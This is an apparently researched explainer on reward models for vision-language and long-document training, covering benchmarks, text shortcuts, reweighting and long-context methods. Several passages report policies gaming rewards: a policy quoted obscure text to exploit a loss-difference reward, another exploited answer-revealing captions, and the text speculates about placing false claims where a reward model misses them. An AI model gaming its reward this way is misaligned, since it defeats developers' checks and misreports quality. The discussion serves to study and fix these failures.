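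The scalar model scored higher on one benchmark and R1-Reward on the other. R1-Reward's lead comes largely from safety pairs, where it scored 99.6% to the scalar model's 42.9%, and coding pairs, where it scored 79.6% to 49.3%. Some of this gap comes from the training data. With BaseReward's full set of 2.8 million pairs, the scalar design reached 81.5% on safety but barely improved on coding, which makes up little of the set.

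The R1-Reward paper reports 56.4% on VL-RewardBench for its scalar baseline, far below R1-Reward's 71.9%. The BaseReward paper reports 76.5% for a scalar model with the same backbone, nominally the same data and also a two-layer head. The head can't explain the difference, since even the worst head in the BaseReward experiments scored 69.1%. Less careful tuning of the R1-Reward baseline is a likelier cause. The 20-point gap between these two versions of the scalar design is larger than the 15.5-point gap between R1-Reward and its baseline.

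Overlap between training and test data adds to the uncertainty. BaseReward, R1-Reward, VL-MDR and Omni-Reward drew training data from RLAIF-V, which shares pairs with VL-RewardBench. Results from Li, Fan and colleagues suggest this overlap could add 4 to 5 points to the models' overall scores on that benchmark.

The differences in speed are clearer. Chen, Huang and colleagues timed several 7-billion-parameter reward models on VL-RewardBench, using a single processor. Their figures work out to about 0.6 seconds per pair for VL-MDR and Skywork-VL (a plain scalar model), 1.2 seconds for UnifiedReward, and 1.5 seconds for UnifiedReward-Think. They also list MM-RLHF-Reward at 0.6 seconds, which is hard to explain if it wrote its critiques before scoring.

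In reinforcement learning, the speed gap grows because pairwise judges need many more judgments. With eight responses to a prompt, a scalar model computes eight scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had R1-Reward compare every pair of responses in both orders, which takes 56 judgments for eight responses. At the speeds above, the scalar model would take about 2.5 seconds and a judge as slow as UnifiedReward-Think about 84 seconds. Comparing each response with only a few others would be faster but give a rougher ranking.

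A generative reward model takes longer but provides an argument that a person can check, although that argument may not be the real basis of the verdict. MM-RLHF-Reward's critiques have a similar limitation, because its scoring head also receives the response and can use features the critique doesn't mention.

VL-MDR offers a different kind of explanation with almost no extra overhead. Its reward is exactly the weighted sum of three named scores, so a developer can see which criterion decided a comparison. However, the scores may not measure what their names suggest. In 64.3% of the original pairs, the AI judges' verdicts on all three criteria matched their overall verdict, perhaps partly because a good overall impression influenced the individual ratings.

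### What developers use

Developers of large multimodal models have not settled on one reward model design. Zhang, Yang and colleagues summarize the designs described in four technical reports from 2025. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL and Kuaishou's Keye-VL used generative reward models. The reward model for Seed1.5-VL outputs only "1" or "2" and can compare a response with a known correct answer. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL used one reward model for text and another for multimodal tasks. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.1V-Thinking used different reward methods for different subjects.

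A known answer can also replace the reward model for some prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared three reward schemes while training a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The first gave a response 1 if it matched the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second used BaseReward to score every response. The third gave 1 for a match and converted BaseReward's score to a number between 0 and 1 for everything else.

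| Reward | MathVista (mathematics, accuracy) | WildVision (conversation, win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8% | 48.4% |
| Exact match | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| R1-Reward | 61.2% | 51.4% |
| BaseReward | 60.9% | 54.0% |
| Exact match and BaseReward | 64.3% | 54.0% |

Exact matching improved performance on mathematics but hurt conversation, while both reward models improved conversation but hurt mathematics. Combining exact matching with BaseReward did well on both, even though the scale of the combined reward is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a wrong answer with a BaseReward score of 3 earns 0.95, almost as much as a correct one.

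## Why do reward models ignore the image, and what reduces it?

A reward model that receives an image may still judge responses almost entirely by their text. This happens when the wording of the responses predicts the preference labels in the training data, because the model can then reach a low loss without using the image. Developers can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by giving more weight to training pairs that a text-only model gets wrong or by building pairs in which both responses have the same style.

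### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a separate scalar reward model on each of three datasets: VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labeled; POVID, whose rejected responses contain inserted errors; and RLHF-V, in which people corrected a model's mistakes. They then tested each reward model on new pairs from all three datasets.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
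|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% on pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. All three datasets favor responses faithful to the image, so a model that had learned to check responses against images should have done well on all of them. The POVID model made no mistakes on its own dataset but did no better than chance on RLHF-V.

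The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 prompts to 3,000, the model trained on it still averaged 78.8% accuracy on the other two datasets, down from 79.3%. The POVID model, trained on 16,000 prompts, averaged 53.9%.

The researchers next removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.2 points on average, so the text alone predicted the labels almost as well as the text and images together. This doesn't prove that a model trained with images ignores them, but accuracy also fell by just 2.8 points when the researchers trained models with images and tested them without.

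Reward models can depend on images much more than this. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes one that checks the visual facts behind each step of an argument, and it lost 12.5 points when the image was removed.

### Measuring reliance on text

To measure how much a reward model depends on shortcuts in the text, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only model on the same dataset, from the same starting point. They used it to divide an unfamiliar test set into pairs it judged correctly and pairs it judged incorrectly. They then compared the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the two groups:

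shortcut-failure degradation = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong

Suppose the text-only model judges 600 of 1,000 pairs correctly. If the ordinary model gets 540 of those 600 right and 200 of the other 400, its accuracy is 90% in the first group and 50% in the second, a gap of 40 points. Its overall accuracy of 74% doesn't show that it does no better than chance on the pairs the text-only model gets wrong.

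Across the six combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data, the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Shortcuts may not account for all of it. Pairs that a text-only model misjudges may be harder, and some have wrong labels, so even a perfect reward model would appear to get them wrong. But Li, Wen and colleagues later narrowed the gap in all six combinations by changing only the training method, so hard or mislabeled pairs can't be the whole explanation.

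### Where the shortcuts come from

Length is the most obvious shortcut. The preferred response is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. A model that learned from POVID to favor short responses would often choose wrongly on RLHF-V.

However, a rule based only on length would get at most about 69% of pairs right in any of these datasets, while the text-only models scored between 85.4% and 99.5%. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in each test set, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so these models had learned to rely mostly on wording rather than length.

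POVID shows how such wording gets into the data. GPT-4V often inserted errors as extra details that the question hadn't asked for. If the question is about the color of a bus, the original answer might be "The bus is red", and the altered one "The bus is red, and a cyclist is waiting beside it". A reward model can learn that unrequested details mark the rejected response, without checking the image for a cyclist. When the researchers slightly changed the wording of one such pair, both the ordinary model and the text-only model failed to give the correct response a higher score. Changing a single fact in a caption leaves fewer of these cues in the text.

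Correcting for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested text reward models on math questions with short correct answers, long correct answers and wrong answers. An older model gave higher scores to long answers, but some of the newest penalized long answers even when they were correct.

Images are also harder to learn from than text, because a picture contains a lot of detail and little of it is relevant to the question. Li, Wen and colleagues tried dividing each image into more pieces to give the model finer detail. This generally helped the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V handle unfamiliar data, but going from 6 pieces to 12 hardly narrowed the gap. Larger models were more accurate overall but still relied on shortcuts.

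### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues' remedy uses a text-only model during training to find the pairs that text can't settle. Two copies of the same starting model train side by side, and each pair goes through these steps:

1. The main model receives the image, the prompt and both responses, and the program computes its Bradley-Terry loss, L.
2. The text-only model receives the same pair without the image, and the program computes its loss, Lₜ.
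3. The program calculates a weight, w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).
4. The main model trains on w × L, with w treated as a fixed number. The text-only model trains on its own unweighted loss.

The table works through three invented pairs.

| Pair | L | Lₜ | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image helps | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Both models find it easy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The text-only model does better | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

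The weight depends on how the two models compare, not on how hard the pair is. A pair that is easy for both gets a weight of 0.5, but it has little effect on training because its loss is already small. When the text-only model does better, the pair gets a low weight, which reduces the pressure on the main model to learn the same shortcut. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so scoring responses takes no extra compute.

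Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the model, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, and GPT-4o graded the choices. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the policy scored 43.4 without selection. Using the ordinary RLHF-V reward model to choose lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted one raised it to 44.5. Reweighting improved the result in all nine combinations of training set and benchmark, though sometimes only slightly.

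Policies can learn text shortcuts too. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a policy on prompts that paired each image with a caption giving away the answer. The policy earned nearly the full reward, but its score with the image alone rose by only 0.12, compared with 0.32 for a policy trained without the captions.

### Building pairs with matching styles

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead of the loss. As in RLAIF-V, one model wrote all the responses to a given prompt, to keep the style similar. The researchers picked that model at random from six.

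GPT-5.2 received a reference answer and scored the responses together on six weighted criteria, including accuracy and completeness. It then scored each response separately, because the order of responses can affect a joint comparison. The researchers kept a pair only if both sets of scores favored the same response.

When all the responses to a prompt were good, the researchers added noise to the image, and the same model then wrote worse ones. When all were bad, a randomly chosen commercial model wrote a better one using the reference answer. In this second kind of pair, the two responses can again come from different models, although varying the commercial model makes its style harder to learn.

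This procedure produced 337,000 pairs. The researchers made another 133,000 from people's choices between generated images. For these, the reward model receives both images, their prompt and two verdicts, "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse. The order of the images is random, so the text can't reveal the right verdict.

With 50,000 pairs, this format reached 63.1% overall accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for Omni-Reward's format, which scores the same prompt once with each image. That format also keeps the text identical within each pair, so the gain must come from something other than removing text shortcuts.

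Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a first reward model on these 470,000 pairs and used it to clean five public datasets, including VLFeedback, POVID and MM-RLHF. Several existing reward models first voted on each pair. Of the pairs where the vote went against the label, the researchers reversed the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. They then kept every pair on which their own model agreed with the label. Several vision-language models judged the remaining pairs in both orders, and the majority verdict became the label. The researchers discarded ties, retrained the reward model on the combined data, and used the improved model to clean that data again. They did this in two rounds, adding new datasets in each.

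| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Overall, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| New pairs and uncleaned public data | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| New pairs and cleaned public data | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 80.5% |

Most of the final accuracy came from the new pairs. Adding uncleaned public data lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 points, while adding the cleaned version raised it by 1.1 points. BaseReward, trained on 2.8 million pairs, reached 75.2% overall. DT2IT-MRM, which uses the same backbone, scored 4.9 points higher than BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench but only 0.3 points higher on VL-RewardBench.

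Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't report a test with the images removed, so none of these figures show whether the model uses images more. The cleaning could even strengthen a shortcut. If the current reward model relies on a pattern in the text, pairs that fit the pattern stay in the dataset unexamined. Pairs that don't fit go to a vote among models that may also neglect the image, whereas Li, Wen and colleagues' method would give those pairs extra weight.

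Reward models can also use a response's position as a shortcut. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the published evaluation of R1-Reward always put the preferred response first, and its program for reading the verdicts was unreliable. In their test, R1-Reward scored 50.8% on VL-RewardBench, below the published 71.9%.

Another way to keep text from deciding a comparison is to keep the response the same and change the image, so the model learns that the response fits one image better than the other. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) raises a mathematical objection to doing this with DPO. DPO's derivation relies on a term that cancels when both responses have the same prompt and image, but not when the images differ.

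### Judges that recognize an error and still reward it

General AI judges also make little use of images. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested six models on two benchmarks, and removing the image never lowered a model's score by more than about 4 points. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, the one with more explanation or detail. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap was 59 points overall and 44.6 points among answers of similar length.

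Poor visual perception only partly explains why reward models ignore the image. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared correct responses with copies in which only the visual facts were wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of these pairs. In more than half of its mistakes, it had answered correctly when asked directly about the picture. They then trained another judge to rank correct responses first, responses with only a visual error second, and responses with both a visual error and bad reasoning last. Training on about 3,000 examples reduced that judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%.

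Judges can also improve without training if they have to write down what the image shows. In Zou and colleagues' method, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrected versions into a reference, and compares the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. The method roughly doubled the time per judgment for the model the researchers timed. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) had an untrained judge describe the images first and then check each response's claims against its description. The judge's accuracy rose by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on visual reasoning.

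### What a text-only model can't catch

The reweighting method corrects only for shortcuts that the text-only model learns. It wouldn't correct a reward model that checks whether a response mentions the main objects in a picture but ignores the details, or one that favors responses because they contain images. Li, Wen and colleagues suggest replacing the text-only model with, for example, one that receives only the image, but they didn't test this. Models that also process sound can use what they see to guess what they should hear. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) reports that none of six reinforcement learning designs removed this shortcut.

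Some preferences can be settled from the text alone, because dangerous advice or an arithmetic mistake makes a response worse whatever the picture shows. A text-only model may judge such pairs well, yet the reweighting method can treat its success as a shortcut and give those pairs less weight. Text-only training data helped with both kinds of flaw in the BaseReward experiments of Zhang, Yang and colleagues. The datasets in Li, Wen and colleagues' experiments consist mainly of image descriptions and questions about images, so their results provide little evidence of how much harm the lower weighting does.

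Tests of image use can also wrongly suggest that a judge ignores the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, edited images so that a false claim became true, and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. On 22 science questions, the edits changed Llama-3.2-Vision's scores, but never by enough to change a verdict. With the original images, though, the model always scored the correct reasoning above a version with a visual error, so it was evidently using the images.

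Blank images can mislead in a different way. Four commercial judges changed their verdicts on 77% of examples when the image was blank, but on only 57% when it was the wrong picture, so they were reacting partly to the absence of any image. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend also leaving the image unedited and testing whether a judge can spot a visual error planted in the response.

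## How are reward models made to work on long documents?

A reward model may be unable to judge answers about a long text even when the text fits in its context window. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four generative reward models and AI judges a text, a question about it and two answers, and asked which answer was better. When the text was under 1,000 tokens, most of them did well, and a 70-billion-parameter model was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, roughly six pages, all four scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one of two tasks.

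### Why accuracy can fall below chance

A model guessing at random would still get about half the pairs right, so a score of 0% needs another explanation, most likely a formatting failure. Given a long document, a generative reward model may start summarizing the text and never give a verdict that the test program can read, which the program counts as a wrong answer. If a model gives a readable verdict on 60% of pairs and is correct on 70% of those, its reported accuracy is 42%, even though the verdicts it gives are better than chance.

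Tang and colleagues found two other problems. The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts, as happened in R1-Reward's training. The models also often gave little attention to influential passages and a lot to irrelevant ones. The researchers found this by comparing attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes as a model processes the current one, with a separate estimate of each token's influence on the output.

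Researchers tried two ways to extend a reward model's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They rescaled how the model represents positions in the text, and they fine-tuned it on long documents. Both methods helped only somewhat on long inputs and made the model worse at judging short ones.

The collapse at 4,000 tokens comes from only two kinds of task. Across all the pairs in Long-RewardBench, Tang and colleagues' benchmark, 9 of 12 models without special training scored above 50% at 4,000 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.9%. At 128,000 tokens, only three of the 12 scored above 50%. Two of the others scored 0% from 16,000 tokens on, but they are built on models with context windows of only about 8,000 tokens.

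### Scoring the response without the prompt

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so it can't make formatting errors, but it can still neglect the prompt, much as other reward models neglect the image. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model on human preferences about chatbot conversations, then deleted more and more of each conversation, starting from the beginning. With the full conversation, the model picked the preferred response 72.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 71.9% with half of the conversation deleted and 68.5% with 90% deleted, and it dropped to 61.8% only when 97% was deleted.

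The test used ordinary conversations, not long documents, and it probably exaggerates the neglect. Dou and colleagues found that the parts of a conversation that matter for judging a response tend to come near the end, so a person who saw only the last tenth might also do fairly well. Their edited examples are more direct evidence, though they are few and selected. When they changed a conversation so that a good response no longer suited it, the score stayed high, and in one case it rose from 2.87 to 2.95.

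Their remedy, AttnRM, has a language model mark the relevant parts of each conversation. The training loss then favors attention to those parts and penalizes concentrating it on a few tokens. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose modestly, from 58.8% to 60.7%. The benefit was larger when the researchers trained policies to write summaries. The policy trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, and lost 29%. That fits the explanation, because checking a summary's accuracy requires using the source.

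### Judging a short version, then restoring the length

To train a reward model on long documents, developers need reliable verdicts about long documents, which people can rarely afford to provide and which even strong models often get wrong. Tang and colleagues got around this by collecting each verdict on a short text and lengthening the text afterwards:

1. They identify the passages needed to judge the responses and set the rest of the document aside.
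2. A strong model reads only those passages and writes a verdict with reasons.
3. They put the other passages back until the text reaches the desired length, up to 128,000 tokens. The verdict should still hold, because the restored passages have no bearing on the question.
4. They fine-tune the reward model to produce the same verdict and reasons from the full text, mixing in ordinary short examples so that it doesn't lose its existing skills.

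A second stage of training makes the reasons agree with the verdicts. It uses preference pairs of judgments rather than answers to the user's question. Several strong models score each response separately and explain their scores. The explanation closest to the consensus goes into the preferred judgment, and outlying explanations go into rejected ones.

The training objective resembles DPO but has no frozen reference model. For each judgment J, let a(J) be the average log-probability per token that the reward model gives to it:

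a(J) = (1/|J|) ln π(J | question, document, responses)

The loss for one preferred judgment J⁺ and V rejected judgments is

L = −ln σ(β[a(J⁺) − average of a(J⁻)] − γ)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers used V = 2, β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5. Suppose the preferred judgment averages −0.5 and the two rejected ones −1.5 and −2.5. The gap is 1.5, so the expression in parentheses is 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75, and the loss is about 1.91. Because of the margin γ, the expression doesn't reach zero until the gap is 5, which would make each token of the preferred judgment about 148 times as likely on average. Training therefore keeps pushing the judgments apart long after the model has put them in the right order.

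Both stages together took at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs for each model.

### How much the training helped

The table shows accuracy on the pairs in Long-RewardBench by input length. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 54% | 48% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B after both stages | 60% | 52% | 56% | 53% | 65% | 87% | 62% |
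| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% | 66% |

The improvement at 128,000 tokens must include better judgment, since a model that learned only to format its guesses would score only 50%. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, though, the trained model scores 52% to 56%, and better formatting could account for nearly all of that gain. The other two models also do best at 128,000 tokens, so the longest pairs must be easier in some way.

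The benchmark's overall score combines these pairs with rankings of two to four responses. Training raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 31.3 to 43.9, compared with 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.7 for Qwen2.5-72B. Tang and colleagues put chance at 37.5, which assumes that a ranking counts only if the whole order is right. But their definition of the score gives partial credit for each response in the right place, so guessing would score about 43. The trained model would then be barely above chance overall, and Gemini would be below it.

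The labels also limit what the benchmark can measure, because they come from automatic metrics that compare each response with a reference answer. For summaries, the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the same order. The researchers made many of the worse responses by removing key documents or cutting off part of the text before a model answered. A reward model that scores well can therefore detect serious gaps, but it may not rank two competent answers as a reader would.

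Most models kept their short-text performance, although Qwen3-8B fell from 81.5% to 78.1% on RewardBench. Two scalar reward models gained only about 2 points on long inputs from the same kind of data, partly because they were already fairly accurate.

In a more practical test, Tang and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, then fine-tuned it on the answers that their smallest reward model scored higher. This improved the model's results on a long-document benchmark, but selecting answers with an ordinary short-text reward model did not.

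Newer general models are better judges of long material, though their accuracy is still uneven. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most of the pairs compare two sets of running notes that a model kept while reading a long text in pieces. The researchers made the worse set by adding irrelevant material to the notes, removing important information from the text or skipping updates. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 74.75%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 52.4%, compared with 38.2% for the older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Claude chose correctly in over 90% of reasoning pairs where the worse notes came from a text with important information missing, but in only about half of those where the worse notes had irrelevant material added.

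### Splitting the judgment into smaller ones

Developers can give a general model a series of short tasks instead of training a reward model to handle the whole document at once. *LongReward*, a method by Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), scores a response from 0 to 10 on each of four dimensions and averages the scores.

 The judge sees the document only for the dimensions that need it:

- Helpfulness and logic: the judge reads only the question and the response.
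- Faithfulness: the judge splits the response into factual statements. For each one, a search tool finds the five most relevant passages of 128 tokens, and the judge decides whether they support the statement fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is ten times the average.
- Completeness: the judge goes through the document in chunks of 4,096 tokens and extracts whatever is relevant to the question. It then checks the response against the combined extracts.

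A response with eight statements, five fully supported, two partially supported and one unsupported, gets 10 × (5 + 2 × 0.5)/8 = 7.5 for faithfulness. The completeness check catches omissions that claim-by-claim checking misses, but it also takes the most computation, since a 128,000-token document has 32 chunks to process.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues compared the four-part score with simpler methods on 464 pairs of responses that people had rated. The score agreed with the human preference 66.2% of the time. When the same judge, GLM-4, read the whole document and compared the two responses directly, it agreed only 57.1% of the time. A short-text reward model that never received the document did about as well, at 58.3%. Dropping either faithfulness or completeness from the average lowered agreement to 57.8%, while dropping helpfulness or logic lowered it by only 3 to 4 points.

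The researchers used these scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. In a blind comparison on 50 long-document prompts, two of the researchers preferred the new policy's response 54% of the time and the old one's 8% of the time. In an automatic check, the share of supported facts rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.9%. But the responses had become longer, with 33 facts on average instead of 22, so unsupported facts per response rose from about 1.8 to 2.3.

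*S2L-RM* uses an existing short-text reward model without giving it the document. A fact checker first selects responses that are close enough to a reference response. The reward model then scores them using only the question, the reference and the response. The results are preliminary, and the approach depends heavily on the reference. If the reference omits an important clause from a contract, the reward model cannot detect the omission from its input.

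Retrieval-augmented generation shortens the input by selecting passages relevant to a question. A policy answers from those passages, and the reward model can check the answer against them. This requires different skills from judging answers to ordinary questions. In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), where reward models pick the best of four responses, a 3-billion-parameter scalar model called Skywork-Reward-V2 was right on 87.5% of ordinary questions but only 57.3% of retrieval-based ones. A 70-billion-parameter scalar model did better on the retrieval-based questions, with 77.5% against 59.7% on the ordinary ones. Most of the other leading models scored about 60% on the ordinary questions, so Skywork's training data may have included preference pairs similar to those in that part of the benchmark.

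### Rewarding a policy for using the document

On long documents, a reward for matching a known answer gives the policy little guidance, because a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the policy missed the right passage or misunderstood it. *LongRLVR* (2026) adds a reward for finding the evidence, but this requires dividing the document into chunks in advance and having the policy name the ones it used.

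Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, let the policy quote the document freely while it reasons. A separate model, which training leaves unchanged, measures how much easier each quotation is to predict once the document and question are available:

reward = 1 − L(quotation | question, document) / L(quotation)

L is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token. If a specific sentence about a lease has a loss of 4.0 without the document and 0.4 with it, the sentence scores 0.9. A stock phrase whose loss falls only from 2.0 to 1.8 scores 0.1. The policy's reward is the average score of its quotations, plus 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for the right format.

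For comparison, the researchers also tried a reward based on the difference between the two losses instead of the ratio. The policy exploited it by quoting obscure text, which is hard to predict without the document and so produced a large difference. A passage whose loss falls from 8.0 to 0.8 would get a reward of 7.2, twice that of the lease sentence, but dividing the difference by the original loss gives both a reward of 0.9.

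LongBench v2 is a multiple-choice test of 503 questions, each with four options, on which human reviewers scored 53.7%. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 36.2% with the ratio, 32.4% with the difference and 32.8% with no reward for quotations. The 3.4-point gain from the ratio over no quotation reward is about 17 questions. A 4-billion-parameter policy gained 5 points.

With this formula, a policy could probably still earn a high reward for quoting something irrelevant, because almost any distinctive sentence becomes easy to predict when the document contains it. The reward for correct answers discourages this only indirectly.

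### Do preferences learned on short text carry over?

Developers have often assumed that reward models trained on short text also work on long documents. According to *LongPO* (2025), Meta limited long inputs to about 0.1% of the data it used to align Llama 3.1, partly to protect the model's performance on short tasks. If training on short text is enough, developers can avoid most of the cost of collecting preferences on long documents.

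*LongPO* assumes that a model answers better when it sees only the relevant part of a document. The model answers a question twice, once from the relevant excerpt and once from the full text. It then trains on this pair with the full document as input, treating the answer from the excerpt as the preferred response and the other as the rejected one. This requires no labels from people or a stronger model, but the answer from the excerpt isn't guaranteed to be better.

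Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the transfer more directly in *SoLoPO*. They took questions whose relevant passages averaged about 1,100 tokens in total and added unrelated documents to make long versions of about 7,500 tokens. They sampled answers, sorted them into preferred and rejected using the known answers, and trained policies on 5,000 pairs from either the short versions or the long ones.

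Their own method trains on the short pairs and adds a penalty that links the two versions. With DPO, the penalty is proportional to

|ln π(y⁺ | short version) − ln π(y⁺ | long version)|

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and π the probability that the policy gives to it. The penalty is zero when the policy is as likely to give the answer from the long version as from the short one, so the policy has to find the relevant passages among the unrelated ones. The rejected answer never needs the long version, which cut DPO's training time by 52% at 9,000 tokens.

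The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. RULER hides the relevant text among unrelated documents, here at lengths of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Training | LongBench questions | RULER questions | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 44.0 | 29.3 |
| Short pairs | 43.2 | 56.6 | 25.5 |
| Long pairs | 46.9 | 62.2 | 29.7 |
| Short pairs with the penalty | 47.8 | 62.8 | 35.2 |

On the first two tests, training on short pairs alone produced about 70% of the gain from long pairs. On LongBench v2, which has longer documents and more varied tasks, training on short pairs alone made the policy worse than it was before training. Short pairs seem to have taught the policy to use evidence it had already found, but not to find evidence in much longer texts. The scores in the first column may be slightly too high for every trained policy, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which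 saved version of each policy to keep.

These tasks suit the method because a short excerpt contains everything that matters. When the whole document matters, as in translation, the short and long versions are identical, so the penalty has no effect.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues also found partial transfer from short preferences to long-document tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.5 on these tasks after DPO on short preferences, 55.6 after DPO on long preferences and 57.3 after DPO on both. The corresponding scores for GLM-4-9B were 56.3, 59.7 and 58.7. The researchers selected the short pairs with a short-text reward model and the long pairs with the four-part score, so the two sets differ in more than length.

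Training on moderately long text can also improve performance on longer text. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained their policies on texts of at most 32,000 tokens. On RULER, the reward for quotations raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 55.0 to 72.0 at 64,000 tokens, twice the maximum training length, but only from 54.9 to 61.5 at 128,000 tokens, four times that length.

### When the response is long

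A reward model may also have to score a long report or story written from a short prompt. Such tasks rarely have reference answers, and Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *From General Reward to Targeted Reward* that general quality ratings are too inaccurate to use in their place. They propose rewards targeted at the particular task.

The preferred responses in *Long-form RewardBench* average about 3,200 tokens. Except in mathematical reasoning, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and scored the responses on them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the preferred response was better than three others. When GPT-4o had to pick the best of the four in one step, it matched these labels only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the task. Like the LongReward results, this suggests that a judge's verdict depends heavily on whether it scores responses on separate criteria. The labels may also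 favor longer responses, since the preferred ones are longer on average in every category.

The best scalar and generative models had nearly the same overall accuracy, about 75%. Generative models did better on mathematical reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2% and most scalar models reached about 70%. But generative models did much worse when they had to score each response separately. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 60.9% to 41.1%, largely because it often gave several responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Ties are also a problem in reinforcement learning, because the policy can't learn anything from equal scores.

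Huang, He and colleagues then tested whether reward models can detect a single flaw in a long response. They inserted a false or harmful statement at different points in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and put a similar but acceptable statement at the same point in the preferred version. GPT-4o missed more errors as responses got longer, especially errors in the middle. A scalar model's accuracy depended less on length, but it was better at detecting errors near the end. The researchers suggest this is because the two inputs it compares in training start with the same prompt and differ only later. A policy trained with such a model could lose little reward for a false claim in its opening paragraphs.

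Scalar and generative models also differ in how well they generalize from shorter training data. Huang, He and colleagues built 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by response length, and trained both types of model on each group. The scalar models were about equally accurate whichever group they were trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer responses, so developers who want written judgments of long reports probably need to train on long examples.

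## How are long videos and agents' screen histories judged?

A reward model that judges a video usually receives only a sample of still frames, and one that judges an AI agent often receives only a shortened record of the agent's work. The input may therefore lack the evidence that separates a good response from a bad one, and better judgment can't make up for that.

### What a sample of frames leaves out

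At one frame every ten seconds, an hour of video comes to 360 frames, or about 207,000 tokens at 576 tokens a frame.

Suppose a reward model sees one frame every ten seconds of a cooking video, and it has to choose between two responses that differ on whether the cook salted the soup. The salting took three seconds and could have begun at any point between two frames, so the chance that a frame shows it is 30%. A model that is always right when it has that frame, and guesses when it doesn't, will be right 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65% of the time. Longer reasoning won't help in the other 70% of cases, because the frames contain no evidence either way. A real model may do even worse, since it may treat the lack of salting in its frames as a sign that the cook added none.

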